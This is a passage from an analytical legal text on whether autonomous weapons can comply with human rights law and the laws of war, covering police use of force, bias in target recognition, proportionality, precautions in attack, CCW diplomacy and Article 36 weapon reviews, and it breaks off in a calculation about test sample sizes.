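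In a 2014 report, Heyns set out when police may use lethal force. It must have a basis in published law, and police may use it only to save someone from death or serious injury. They must have no gentler way to do so, may use no more force than they need, and must face an immediate threat, "a matter of seconds, not hours". They may not shoot a fleeing thief who endangers nobody, even if he will otherwise escape. Under what Heyns calls the "protect life" principle, police may intentionally take a life only to save another.

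States must also plan operations to avoid the need to shoot. In a 1995 case, soldiers had killed suspected terrorists because they mistakenly believed the suspects were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights found that the shooting did not violate the right to life, because the soldiers acted in good faith, but that the poor control and organisation of the operation did. When an autonomous weapon fires, no soldier holds a belief that a court could examine, so judges would have to assess the killing almost entirely by how people had planned the operation and set up the weapon.

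In war, whether a killing is arbitrary depends largely on the laws of war. Gomes Beirão and Wouters (2024) explain in *Towards an International Legal Framework for Lethal Artificial Intelligence* that the International Court of Justice held in 2004 that human rights treaties continue to apply in armed conflict, but lawyers treat the laws of war as the more specific rules and use them to interpret the right to life. An attack on enemy soldiers that complies with the laws of war is therefore not arbitrary, while an indiscriminate or disproportionate attack is.

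### One gun at a trench and at a border

Suppose a manufacturer sells a gun with a thermal camera and a motion sensor. Its target profile is a warm, upright, human-sized shape moving towards it within 200 metres. An army places one of these guns in front of a trench, and a border force places another beside a fence in peacetime. At each site, an officer switches the gun on at dusk and off at dawn.

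| Question | In front of the trench | At the border post |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may a human guard shoot? | Enemy fighters, unless they are surrendering or out of action | Someone about to kill or seriously injure another person |
| Must the threat be immediate? | No | Yes, within seconds |
| Must the guard try other means first? | Generally not | Yes, such as persuasion, a warning or lesser force |
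| What can the gun detect? | A person approaching, but not which side they are on | A person approaching, but not whether they are dangerous |

The gun in front of the trench might be lawful if the army had good reason to think that only enemy soldiers would cross that ground. But it would also fire at a soldier walking forward with his hands up. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not create a significant risk of such violations.

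The border gun would kill unlawfully even if it recognised people perfectly, because walking towards a fence does not threaten anyone's life.

Engineers could give the gun a better target profile, so that it fired only at someone already shooting. This would come much closer to the legal test. But if the post is unstaffed, the attacker endangers only equipment, and police may not kill to protect property. If guards are present, the gun might save them, but attackers are so rare at a border that even a small error rate could mean most of the people it shot were harmless, just as most vehicles hit on a road with hardly any military traffic could be civilian.

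Gomes Beirão and Wouters relay an objection from other scholars that would apply even to accurate autonomous weapons. It holds that a person must be actively involved in every use of force, because human rights law requires an individual assessment of the circumstances each time and programmers can only set general conditions in advance. Heyns's comparison with a mandatory death sentence is much stronger in policing than in war, because police have to judge the individual in front of them.

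The two settings can also overlap. Soldiers who occupy a town may have to police a protest there, and the stricter test then applies to them. A gun that was lawful to use against enemy troops could become unlawful when it faces protesters, even in the same position.

### Which objections better machines would answer

Human Rights Watch describes many of its concerns as "intrinsic and immutable". This is true of fewer of them than the phrase suggests.

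Human Rights Watch bases its argument about the right to life mostly on the limits of machines, which miss cues in a person's voice or face, cannot judge how much force a situation calls for, and cannot talk an armed man into giving up. It expects machines never to match people at some of these tasks, but this is a forecast about technology and could be wrong. The claim about negotiation looks weakest now that language models can hold long conversations. A separate concern is that people may not know how to behave in front of an armed machine, and that it may mistake their fear for a threat. Better sensors would not necessarily solve this.

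Much of the argument about peaceful assembly is technical too. Protesters may push, block traffic or carry mock weapons without making a demonstration violent, and a machine would have to distinguish an attacker from someone hitting back in self-defence. But Human Rights Watch also expects fear of the weapons to keep people at home. More accurate machines would not remove this deterrent effect, and might strengthen it if a repressive government used them. The effect is plausible, but Human Rights Watch offers no measurement of it.

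The privacy argument applies even to accurate machines, since developers may need more personal data to improve them. Human Rights Watch thinks that training and using the weapons would probably require mass surveillance. This is relevant to a weapon that recognises faces or gaits, but not to the gun with a heat sensor or a munition that targets tanks. Human Rights Watch adds that collecting the data may have no legitimate aim because the finished weapons would violate other rights, but this point depends on its other arguments succeeding.

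The right to a remedy obliges states to investigate and prosecute serious violations and to provide reparation. Human Rights Watch argues that operators could not foresee what an opaque system would do or punish it afterwards. Engineers might make systems easier to understand, but punishing a machine would still be meaningless. Legislators could remove the legal obstacles to a remedy, such as the immunity that American defence contractors often have.

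### Whom a target profile misreads

The argument about discrimination has the most data to support it, though the data come from civilian software. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of three commercial programs that classify people's gender from their faces. Human Rights Watch reports that the error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women it was over 20% in one program and over 34% in the other two.

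These error rates are for classifying gender, which an army does not need to do in order to shoot, but they show how an average can hide a failure. Suppose a program misclassifies 0.8% of the people in one group and 34% of those in another, and the second group makes up 5% of the test images. The overall error rate is only about 2.5%, and a buyer who saw only that figure would not learn that the program misclassifies about a third of the second group.

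People with disabilities are hard to represent in a target profile because their bodies and movements vary so much. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a system mistaking a shiny cane held close to the body for a gun. It also describes a test in which an AI model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. More training data made the model more confident in its mistake. This single test does not show how often such errors would occur. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022) mentions first-hand accounts of people with disabilities who could not open a bank account because a system could not record their fingerprints or voice.

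The design of the weapon determines whether a recognition error kills or spares someone. The border gun looks for upright shapes, so it might fail to detect a person in a wheelchair and not fire. A weapon that holds fire when it recognises a civilian would endanger the same person if its developers had trained it only on people walking. Safeguards can also discriminate. If the gun orders people to stop and fires at those who keep moving, it may kill a deaf person who did not hear the order. A human officer can make the same mistake, but can also notice a hearing aid and decide not to shoot.

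Training data can also put young men at risk. If developers rely on military records in which most fighters are male, the system may learn to treat being male as evidence of being a fighter. More varied data could correct some of these errors, although collecting it might mean more surveillance of the groups concerned. Developers would still have no way to correct a government's choice of targets. For example, a gun with equal error rates for everyone would be discriminatory if police used it only in one minority's neighbourhoods.

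In the Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), states provisionally agreed on measures to reduce unintended bias "as much as possible", including bias in data sets. To show that it had reduced bias, an army would have to measure errors separately for each group of people, not only on average.

### The UN's human rights bodies and Amnesty International

In 2019 the Human Rights Committee wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking human compassion and judgment "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with the right to life. This puts the burden of proof on the state, though Gomes Beirão and Wouters point out that the committee has not declared all autonomous weapons unlawful. The committee was stricter about protests, writing in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against participants.

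The UN human rights office, a separate body from the committee, went further the same year. Michelle Bachelet, then its head, repeated a recommendation that police never use such weapons at assemblies, even less-lethal ones. In 2021 she backed the secretary-general's call for a global ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Her successor, Volker Türk, urged states in June 2026 to regulate autonomous weapons quickly, according to the news agency BSS (2026).

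Amnesty International regards autonomous weapons as inherently unlawful in all policing, whether or not they are designed to kill. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), it argues that a machine that follows fixed instructions cannot keep reassessing whether force is still necessary, while one that adapts to people's behaviour becomes unpredictable and is no longer under meaningful human control. The point about fixed instructions is convincing, but the claim about adaptive machines goes too far, because engineers can let a machine adapt in some ways, such as by holding fire, without letting it add new grounds for shooting.

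Amnesty wants a treaty that prohibits weapons triggered by a person's presence or characteristics. Because police use weapons almost exclusively against people, such a ban would in effect keep autonomous weapons out of policing. The ICRC also proposed one in August 2026, because the expert group's draft did not contain it.

### Robots that might spare lives

Supporters of police robots can point out that human officers are not a safe alternative. Heyns cited an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about 4% of all violent deaths. Arkin's point about fear also applies to police, since a robot with a stun weapon could risk waiting. International standards on policing also encourage states to develop weapons that incapacitate people without killing them.

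This is a good argument for robots but a weaker one for autonomy, because an officer who operates a robot from a safe distance is also out of danger and can take time to talk. Police have already used remote-controlled robots, though not always to spare lives. In 2016 Dallas police killed a man with one, and San Francisco's police later proposed a policy that would allow their lethal use in extreme circumstances. Autonomy mainly adds speed and saves staff. Speed could matter against someone who is already shooting, but in most confrontations police are supposed to slow things down.

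Less-lethal weapons can also kill. Gomes Beirão and Wouters list tasers, rubber bullets and tear gas as examples, and they expect governments to adopt autonomous versions more readily because such weapons seem less controversial. A police force that thought its robots harmless might use them more often, which could offset some of the lives saved.

### Human rights in a treaty on weapons of war

Some governments do not want human rights language in a CCW instrument because the CCW regulates weapons of war and the laws of war take priority in armed conflict. They are mostly right about the battlefield, and Human Rights Watch accepts that the laws of war determine which wartime killings are arbitrary. The right to life still requires states to investigate suspicious deaths, but it hardly changes whom soldiers may attack. Whether autonomous weapons violate the right to life in war therefore depends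 largely on whether they can comply with the laws of war.

The laws of war do not apply at the border post in peacetime, so a rule based only on them would leave the border gun unregulated. The experts' text of December 2025 refers to "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), but does not name human rights law. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 some delegations opposed even concepts of human control because existing laws of war do not contain them. In a September 2026 statement to the expert group, Human Rights Watch asked for explicit references to human rights law but said they could wait for treaty negotiations.

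That was a sensible concession in a forum where one state can block a text, but those negotiations have not begun. In November 2026, CCW members gave the expert group two more years to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The UN General Assembly may be a better place to deal with policing because it can decide by majority vote. The agenda for its May 2025 consultations included the right to life, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Legal Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

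Governments can restrict their own police without waiting for either forum. Heyns called national law the first line of defence for the right to life, and in many cases effectively the last. A parliament could require an officer to decide on each use of force by a police or border robot, whatever diplomats agree about weapons of war.

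## Whether an autonomous attack can satisfy the laws of war

Many opponents of autonomous weapons say that nobody can use them without breaking the laws of war. Those laws bind states, armed groups and the people who fight for them, not weapons, so the question is whether a commander may lawfully launch a particular weapon at a particular place and time. Both sides often argue instead as if the weapon itself had to obey the law.

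### When a weapon or an attack is indiscriminate

Both camps agree that an autonomous attack rests on human decisions. The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstract entities that can follow the law only through human decisions, and that a human always makes the decision to launch an autonomous weapon. In *Out of the Loop*, an early defence of the weapons, the US Naval War College lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) call it "somewhat misleading" to say that humans are out of the loop, because people still make all the judgments the law requires, but make them earlier.

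A weapon is unlawful in itself if its users cannot aim it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Otherwise its legality depends on how they use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to hit a particular target in a city, so firing them at cities was unlawful. But Schmitt and Thurnher do not consider the Scud itself unlawful, because an army could fire it at troops in open desert. They apply the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that cannot tell military vehicles from civilian ones at all. A commander could lawfully use it against tanks in remote desert or launch it from warships far from shipping routes, but using it along a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be legally doubtful. Its users would have to be able to confine it to the empty area, and arguably to a limited time, since few places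 stay free of civilians.

Whether an autonomous weapon is lawful also depends on its intended use. If a weapon were designed to attack people in cities but could not distinguish fighters from civilians, Schmitt and Thurnher would call the weapon itself indiscriminate. The ICRC likewise judges a weapon by the normal or expected circumstances of its use. It expects some autonomous weapons to fail this test, especially those that keep learning after activation and so may strike in circumstances their users did not foresee. It compares launching such a weapon to "blind firing".

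This argument is strong for a munition that can change its own target profile in flight, but weaker for one that is merely opaque. A commander who cannot explain why a neural network picks out tanks may still know, from thorough tests in similar conditions, how often it picks out something else. The ICRC wants users to be able to understand, predict and explain a weapon's effects. Of these, prediction matters most for distinction, although an explanation would help users notice when conditions no longer resemble those of the tests.

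### A tank, and a bus that carried troops an hour ago

An object must meet two conditions at the moment of the strike to be a military objective. It must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage. A working tank normally meets both conditions all day. A bus the enemy has requisitioned to take soldiers to the front meets them only while the enemy is using it for that.

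Suppose scouts see soldiers board a bus at 11:00, and at noon an officer launches a munition whose target profile includes that type of bus. By then the soldiers have got off, and the bus is driving back with evacuees. Its use has changed but its shape, engine heat and radar signature have not, so a better sensor of the same kind would not help.

Objects that are military by purpose are even harder to identify, because the attacker has to know what the enemy plans to do, such as cross a certain bridge. The ICRC thinks a general target profile cannot capture the varied clues to such plans. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to presume that a normally civilian object is civilian if they are in doubt. Lawyers disagree about whether this presumption binds states outside the protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher think the disagreement matters little, because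 an attack based on an unreasonable conclusion is unlawful anyway.

For these reasons the ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, a proposal it repeated to the expert group in August (ICRC, 2026). Such targets are also easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, but fleeing civilians may well be driving the same model of utility truck as enemy soldiers. Some difficulties would remain, because a tracked ambulance may have the same hull as a troop carrier, and a tank's crew can surrender.

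### Fighters who stop fighting and civilians who start

People can gain or lose protection from attack within seconds. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or is defenceless because of wounds or sickness. They may attack a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting, but only while that participation lasts. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the enemy, but not if he means to sell them for personal gain, even though a camera would record the same scene in both cases.

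Lawyers disagree about how hard it is for a machine to recognise surrender. Trabucco and Heller think it needs only to recognise clear signs, such as a white flag or raised hands, without understanding the context, and they expect it to do so easily. The ICRC replies that there is no single agreed sign. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. Sensors may also confuse a soldier laying down a rifle with one about to shoulder it.

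Engineers could avoid the disagreement about flags by making the weapon hold fire whenever it detects a white flag, whatever the flag means, because the law never obliges an army to shoot. Enemy soldiers could exploit this, but as Schmitt and Thurnher point out, fighters have for centuries pretended to be civilians to avoid weapons under human control. The wounded are a harder problem, because a man lying still may be unconscious or aiming a rifle. A weapon that spared everyone lying down would be lawful in this respect but nearly useless, because soldiers under fire lie down.

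These errors are worse at scale. The laws of war prohibit denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise surrender or injury could have this result even if nobody ordered it, because it would keep striking people who were already out of the fight.

The law does not require certainty about a target, but it does not specify how much doubt is too much. Schmitt and Thurnher propose asking whether a reasonable human attacker with all the information available to the weapon would strike. In their view, programmers could score the evidence, so that a child-sized figure would lower the likelihood that a target is lawful and a fired weapon would raise it. Commanders could tolerate more doubt in heavy fighting than in a quiet district. On the road where 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, a vehicle that the system flags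 has about a 66% chance of being military. Few reasonable officers would fire if they knew there was a one-in-three chance of hitting a family car. The munition would need a much higher threshold of evidence for firing, and it would then miss more tanks.

### Estimating civilian harm and weighing it

To judge proportionality, an attacker estimates the expected civilian harm and military advantage, then decides whether the harm would be excessive. Computers can already help estimate the harm. The US military has a method that does this using a weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming an autonomous weapon to make similar estimates.

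Suppose a tank is parked beside a farmhouse where four people live. Each has a 50% chance of being at home, and the warhead would kill each person at home with a probability of 30%. The expected number of civilian deaths is then

4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.

A machine can do the calculation, though the result depends on the accuracy of the data and will be badly wrong if planners have a school recorded as a military base.

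The weighing is different because military advantage and deaths have no common unit. Destroying the tank may save many of the attacker's troops if it is shelling them, but it achieves little if the tank is far behind the front and out of fuel. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 in both cases. Schmitt and Thurnher make the same point with a command post whose destruction would kill five civilians. Destroying it yields more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat.

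Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a human weigh civilian harm against military advantage beforehand and give the machine a limit on civilian deaths for each type of target. In intense fighting, they write, "valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable". If destroying a tank did not justify any civilian deaths at that stage, the commander would not launch a weapon with that limit. More advanced weapons might raise the limit when tanks gather or head for the front. Human Rights Watch had argued that no program could reproduce the human judgment involved. Schmitt and Thurnher answer that the law requires commanders to be reasonable, not perfect, and that commanders are judged by what they expected. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and 15 civilians die, the attack is lawful as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

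This shows that a commander can sometimes make the judgment beforehand, but a preset limit on expected civilian deaths has two weaknesses. First, circumstances can change after launch. If a bridge collapses 40 minutes later and the tanks can no longer reach the front, destroying one may achieve far less, but the limit will still allow the same risk to civilians. Second, very different risks can have the same expected deaths. A 1% chance of killing 60 bus passengers also gives an expected 0.6 deaths, but a commander could reasonably refuse that risk while accepting the one at the farmhouse.

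If ten munitions are each expected to kill 0.6 civilians, every strike falls below the limit of one death, but together they can be expected to kill six people. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, hold that commanders should assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its separate parts. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a common aim, such as disabling the radars of one air-defence system, but says that otherwise each strike must be proportionate by itself. Under that rule, destroying nine important tanks would not justify killing a family to hit a tenth that no longer mattered.

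Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, views the weapons more favourably than the ICRC does, but concludes that an army must constantly update them with information about military advantage. Such updates would deal with the collapsed bridge, but they require a working data link, and one of the main reasons armies want autonomy is that an enemy may jam the link. Where the link works, an officer could often use it to stop the strike as well as to update the limit.

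### Calling off an attack that nobody is watching

The duty to take precautions includes calling off an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive. Taken literally, this oddly means that an officer who launches an unsupervised weapon never has to cancel the attack, because nobody is watching for either problem to become apparent to them.

The ICRC, however, holds that commanders must keep gathering information during the attack as far as feasible, and that instructions given beforehand are not enough by themselves. It also holds that commanders cannot use the weapon's autonomy as an excuse. If they could feasibly use a weapon that lets a person intervene, and doing so would reduce the danger to civilians, the law may require them to choose it.

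Schmitt and Thurnher similarly think a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. They also expect commanders to use other sources of information, for example by sending a drone, if they can spare one, to locate enemy forces before launching the munition. The same duty can favour autonomous weapons. Trabucco and Heller argue that if these weapons came to spare civilians better than soldiers do, states that owned them would have to use them.

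Shelling can be lawful even though gunners cannot recall a shell, so an autonomous attack is not unlawful merely because nobody can recall the weapon. But gunners who shell a known position have judged that target, and far less can change during a shell's flight than during an autonomous weapon's two-hour search.

Engineers can program the weapon to cancel some attacks itself. It might hold fire when it detects a crowd near a tank, or when the expected harm exceeds its limit. This works only for changes that somebody anticipated and a sensor can measure. If the two armies agree a ceasefire half an hour after launch, the munition's sensors will detect no change on the road, and only a message from a person or the end of the mission will stop it.

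The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where they cannot, it wants a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism. This eventually ends the danger but does not prevent a wrong strike before then. Users' duties depend on what is "feasible", meaning practically possible given humanitarian and military considerations. Sassòli thinks lawyers will have to redefine feasibility for autonomous attacks. They would need to decide, for example, whether an army that could have afforded a jam-resistant link may claim that supervision was not feasible because it bought a cheaper munition without one.

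### Judging every possible strike in advance

The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger it, so the ICRC holds that the user must judge every possible strike before activating the weapon. Each strike must comply with the law, whatever triggers it and wherever in the area it occurs, for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after launch.

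This test rests on a disputed view of what an attack is. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and strikes something as a separate attack, but says that all these attacks begin at activation. It notes that a CCW protocol similarly applies several rules about attacks from the moment soldiers lay a mine. An alternative reading treats the whole two-hour operation as a single attack, which might let a commander offset a bad strike against several good ones. The ICRC's reading prevents this. It also fits the requirement for human judgment, because launch is the last point at which a person is certain to exercise it.

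For the munition over the road, the officer would have to consider at least these possibilities.

| Possible trigger | Could a strike be lawful? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A working tank, with no civilians nearby | Yes, unless the crew is surrendering | Supervision |
| A tank beside a column of refugees | Only if the expected harm is not excessive | A shorter mission or supervision |
| A bus that carried troops earlier | Not unless it is again a military objective | Restricting targets to military objectives by nature |
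| A tracked ambulance on medical duty | No | A more specific target profile |
| A tracked excavator on civilian work | No | A road without civilian traffic |

Limits on time and area reduce the number of possible strikes the officer must consider. Suppose that 60 vehicles an hour enter a 20-kilometre stretch of road and drive along it at 40 kilometres an hour. The road holds 30 vehicles at launch, and 120 more arrive during a two-hour search, so the munition may encounter 150. If the officer limits the search to five kilometres and 15 minutes, it may encounter only about 22. If 2% of the vehicles are military and the system has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each civilian vehicle, the chance that it flags at least one falls from 77% to 20%.

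However, if the munition does strike, it still has a one-in-three chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, because the mix of traffic has not changed. A short mission over a small area is useful mainly because the officer can know more about it. Scouts can watch five kilometres of road and report that no civilians are there, which is likely to remain true for 15 minutes. If the officer knows only that the usual traffic is on the road, launching for 15 minutes is hardly more defensible than launching for two hours.

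A limit on the number of strikes means that someone has to check the results before the attack continues. If the army sends enough munitions to hit all 29 flagged vehicles, they will destroy about ten civilian ones. If an officer has to inspect the results after three strikes, the munitions will on average have hit one civilian vehicle by then, and the officer can call off the remaining strikes.

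Some weapons already let commanders choose whether a person or the weapon selects the target. *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2017) describes the British Brimstone missile, which pilots can fire in two modes. In one, the missile searches a set area for armoured vehicles and attacks what it finds. In the other, a person marks the specific target with a laser. Operators choose the mode based partly on whether civilians or friendly troops are nearby.

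The ICRC's test is more plausible as a duty to foresee what could reasonably happen, and to launch only if the foreseeable strikes would be lawful, than as a duty to guarantee every strike. Such a guarantee sounds impossible because every sensor makes mistakes, and no other weapon has to meet that standard. The first reading also fits the ICRC's own proposals, under which users should predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Schmitt and Thurnher reach a similar result from the ordinary standard of reasonableness. They note that the more time passes after the last human programming, the more likely unexpected results become, and the less reasonable it generally is to use the weapon.

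The two-hour mission over the mixed road fails even the milder version of the test. The ICRC says that launching a weapon against military vehicles is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, and here the officer should expect about one strike in three to hit a civilian vehicle. The same munition could be lawful if it had a short time limit and a target profile for tanks, and was used over a track that scouts had found free of civilians. Cases between these are harder, such as the road where half the vehicles are military and about 1% of strikes go wrong. The ICRC would not allow the weapon there, because it wants new rules to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians altogether. Schmitt and Thurnher might allow it if the expected harm was proportionate and no better weapon was available.

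### What "cannot comply" might mean

The claim that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the laws of war may mean that no machine ever could, that present machines cannot, or that a given weapon cannot in a given setting, and each version needs different evidence.

Noel Sharkey, the roboticist whose scale of human control Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted, came close to the first claim in 2012. His three reasons, as Trabucco and Heller summarise them, were that sensors can detect that something is human but little else, that no definition of a civilian exists that programmers could turn into code, and that the necessary common sense is probably "computationally intractable". The first reason is much weaker now. By 2022 a commercial scanner could identify the type of weapon a person was carrying through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy, although identifying weapons is much easier in a doorway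 than on a battlefield, and carrying a gun does not prove that someone is a fighter. The second reason is also weaker now that programs learn from examples instead of written definitions, though somebody still has to label the examples correctly.

The third reason is a prediction, and nobody has shown that compliance is impossible for every machine. Heller predicts the opposite, that it is "only a matter of time" before the weapons comply better than soldiers. Even some critics accept this possibility. An article for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI accepts that machines might one day outperform people even on proportionality.

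The ICRC argues that humans cannot delegate to machines the legal judgment an attack requires. This argument does not depend on predictions about how well machines will perform, so even a perfect machine would not refute it. But it only establishes that a human must make the judgment. An officer who judges that an attack on tanks in an empty desert is lawful, and then launches an autonomous munition against them, has not delegated that judgment.

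There is better evidence that current machines cannot comply with the laws of war in many settings, because recognition software loses accuracy in unfamiliar scenes. Trabucco and Heller themselves accept that current systems struggle to recognise objects in dense cities and that machine judgment lags behind human judgment. But this claim will need revising as the technology changes, and it was never true of a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles.

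The claim about particular settings is the most useful to a commander and the least disputed. Schmitt and Thurnher accept it for indiscriminate weapons on roads that carry both civilian and military traffic. In situations where a weapon cannot distinguish lawful targets, Trabucco and Heller would let it attack only categories that are "without question, targetable", a fix they call straightforward. This is close to the ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature. The two camps still disagree strongly about whether states need a treaty, but they would give the officer at the road rather similar advice.

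They differ more over the comparison with human soldiers. The scene that Trabucco and Heller propose for testing, with women cutting grass, happened in Afghanistan. American soldiers mistook the women's sickles for guns, and took the women for men because they were using their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and 17. Schmitt and Thurnher cite the American pilots who in 1994 flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, took them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons under human control.

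Heller reports that another critic, the legal scholar Marta Bo, considers the comparison conceptually "problematic", and that Schwarz and Renic call it unproductive. They are right that a particular attack is not lawful just because the weapon does better than soldiers on average. An officer who expects a munition to strike civilian vehicles indiscriminately cannot defend the attack by arguing that tired soldiers would have done worse. But the comparison matters when an officer must choose between two lawful ways to attack, because the duty to take precautions then favours the one likely to harm fewer civilians. It also helps define what is reasonable, since courts cannot expect commanders to achieve accuracy that no available weapon or soldier could offer.

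### The states that call existing law sufficient

Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules. At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST. Most participating governments replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

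In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes delegates arguing over whether an agreement would "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". By half past three on the last morning, a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared. According to a UN transcript, Turkey had told the expert group two months earlier that references to human control in the group's report created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control.

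These states are right in the sense that existing law covers autonomous weapons. An officer who launches a crude munition over a busy road breaks the rule against indiscriminate attacks, whether or not a treaty mentions autonomy. The ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits on these weapons and rules out some of them. A state that takes the existing rules seriously should also rigorously review the legality of new weapons.

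States can accept the same law and still draw different limits from it. One army might consider intelligence from that morning good enough for a two-hour mission, while another might insist on a live link. The ICRC wants new rules partly because they would set the same limits for both armies. The expert group has made some progress towards common limits. In its 2023 report, it said states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its draft of December 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, added the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects.

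Supporters of existing law can fairly object that a time or distance limit diplomats chose for a town would suit the open sea badly. That objection supports letting commanders set the figures for each mission, but it does not justify letting them set none. The passage in the December draft contains no figures either. It would require the officer to set limits on the munition, but would not specify how many wrong strikes are too many.

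## Legal review and testing before use

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review when an army decides whether to acquire a weapon. Reviewers rely heavily on test results, which are unusually hard to interpret for autonomous weapons.

### What Article 36 requires

A state that has joined the protocol must review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. It must determine whether using the weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty falls on the state, not the manufacturer. A state that buys a munition abroad should do its own review, because it may have joined different treaties from the seller or plan to use the munition in different places.

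Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it would be indiscriminate in its expected use. They can also attach conditions, such as approving a munition for use at sea but not over land.

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but outsiders know of regular review procedures in perhaps only a couple of dozen. An exact count is impossible because Article 36 does not oblige states to announce their reviews or publish the results. Governments have an understandable reason for secrecy, since a thorough review of the munition would record what its sensor mistakes for a tank, and an enemy could use that information. But secrecy prevents outsiders from distinguishing a rigorous review from a formality. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon was saying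 little about its own reviews in October 2023. States could at least publish their methods and the kinds of terrain and traffic in which they tested a weapon, without revealing its weaknesses.

### Why autonomy strains the review

Lawyers reviewing a rifle examine the bullet but not the choice of target, which is left to the soldier. The munition's target profile partly determines that choice, so its reviewers must also examine how it selects targets. Shaya's tests in unfamiliar scenes showed that this selection depends on the setting. An approval should therefore specify the terrain, traffic and weather it covers, as well as the munition. Otherwise, an army could use test results from a desert to justify launching over a town.

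Article 36 does not specify when a modified weapon counts as a new one, so it is unclear which software updates require another review. Suppose engineers retrain the munition to recognise a new enemy troop carrier. The airframe and warhead stay the same, but the munition may now also strike tracked excavators that it used to ignore. A sensible test is whether the change could affect what the weapon strikes, which would exempt a longer-lasting battery but not a retrained network. Engineers cannot tell from the size of an update how much it will change the munition's targets, so they may have to test the munition to find out whether it needs another review. A weapon that keeps learning after activation can also change without an update.

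It may also be unclear which components count as part of a weapon. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems. It covers any combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without its operator's intervention. The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines this wording in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, which left out a weather station that gives a missile battery useful but unnecessary data. In a network, the sensor that finds a target, the program that confirms it and the weapon that fires can all change from one strike to the next. Because the new wording covers anything capable of playing one of these parts, Sari thinks that sensors and software that are not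 weapons themselves might need an Article 36 review. The group's chair said the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

A network of 20 sensors, three recognition programs and 40 munitions, any of which can work together, would have 2,400 combinations, too many to test one by one. But testing each part separately could miss a program that works well with one drone's camera and badly with another's. Reviewers could limit the work by focusing on the parts whose output determines what the network strikes, such as the recognition programs but not the weather station. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that the American definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that selects targets and commands munitions. The paper also argues that the United States should field such software sooner, so support for reviewing it is not limited to opponents.

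### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose testers fly the munition past *n* civilian vehicles, with its warhead removed, and it never attacks one. Its true rate of wrong attacks, *p*, could still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can calculate the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

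*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

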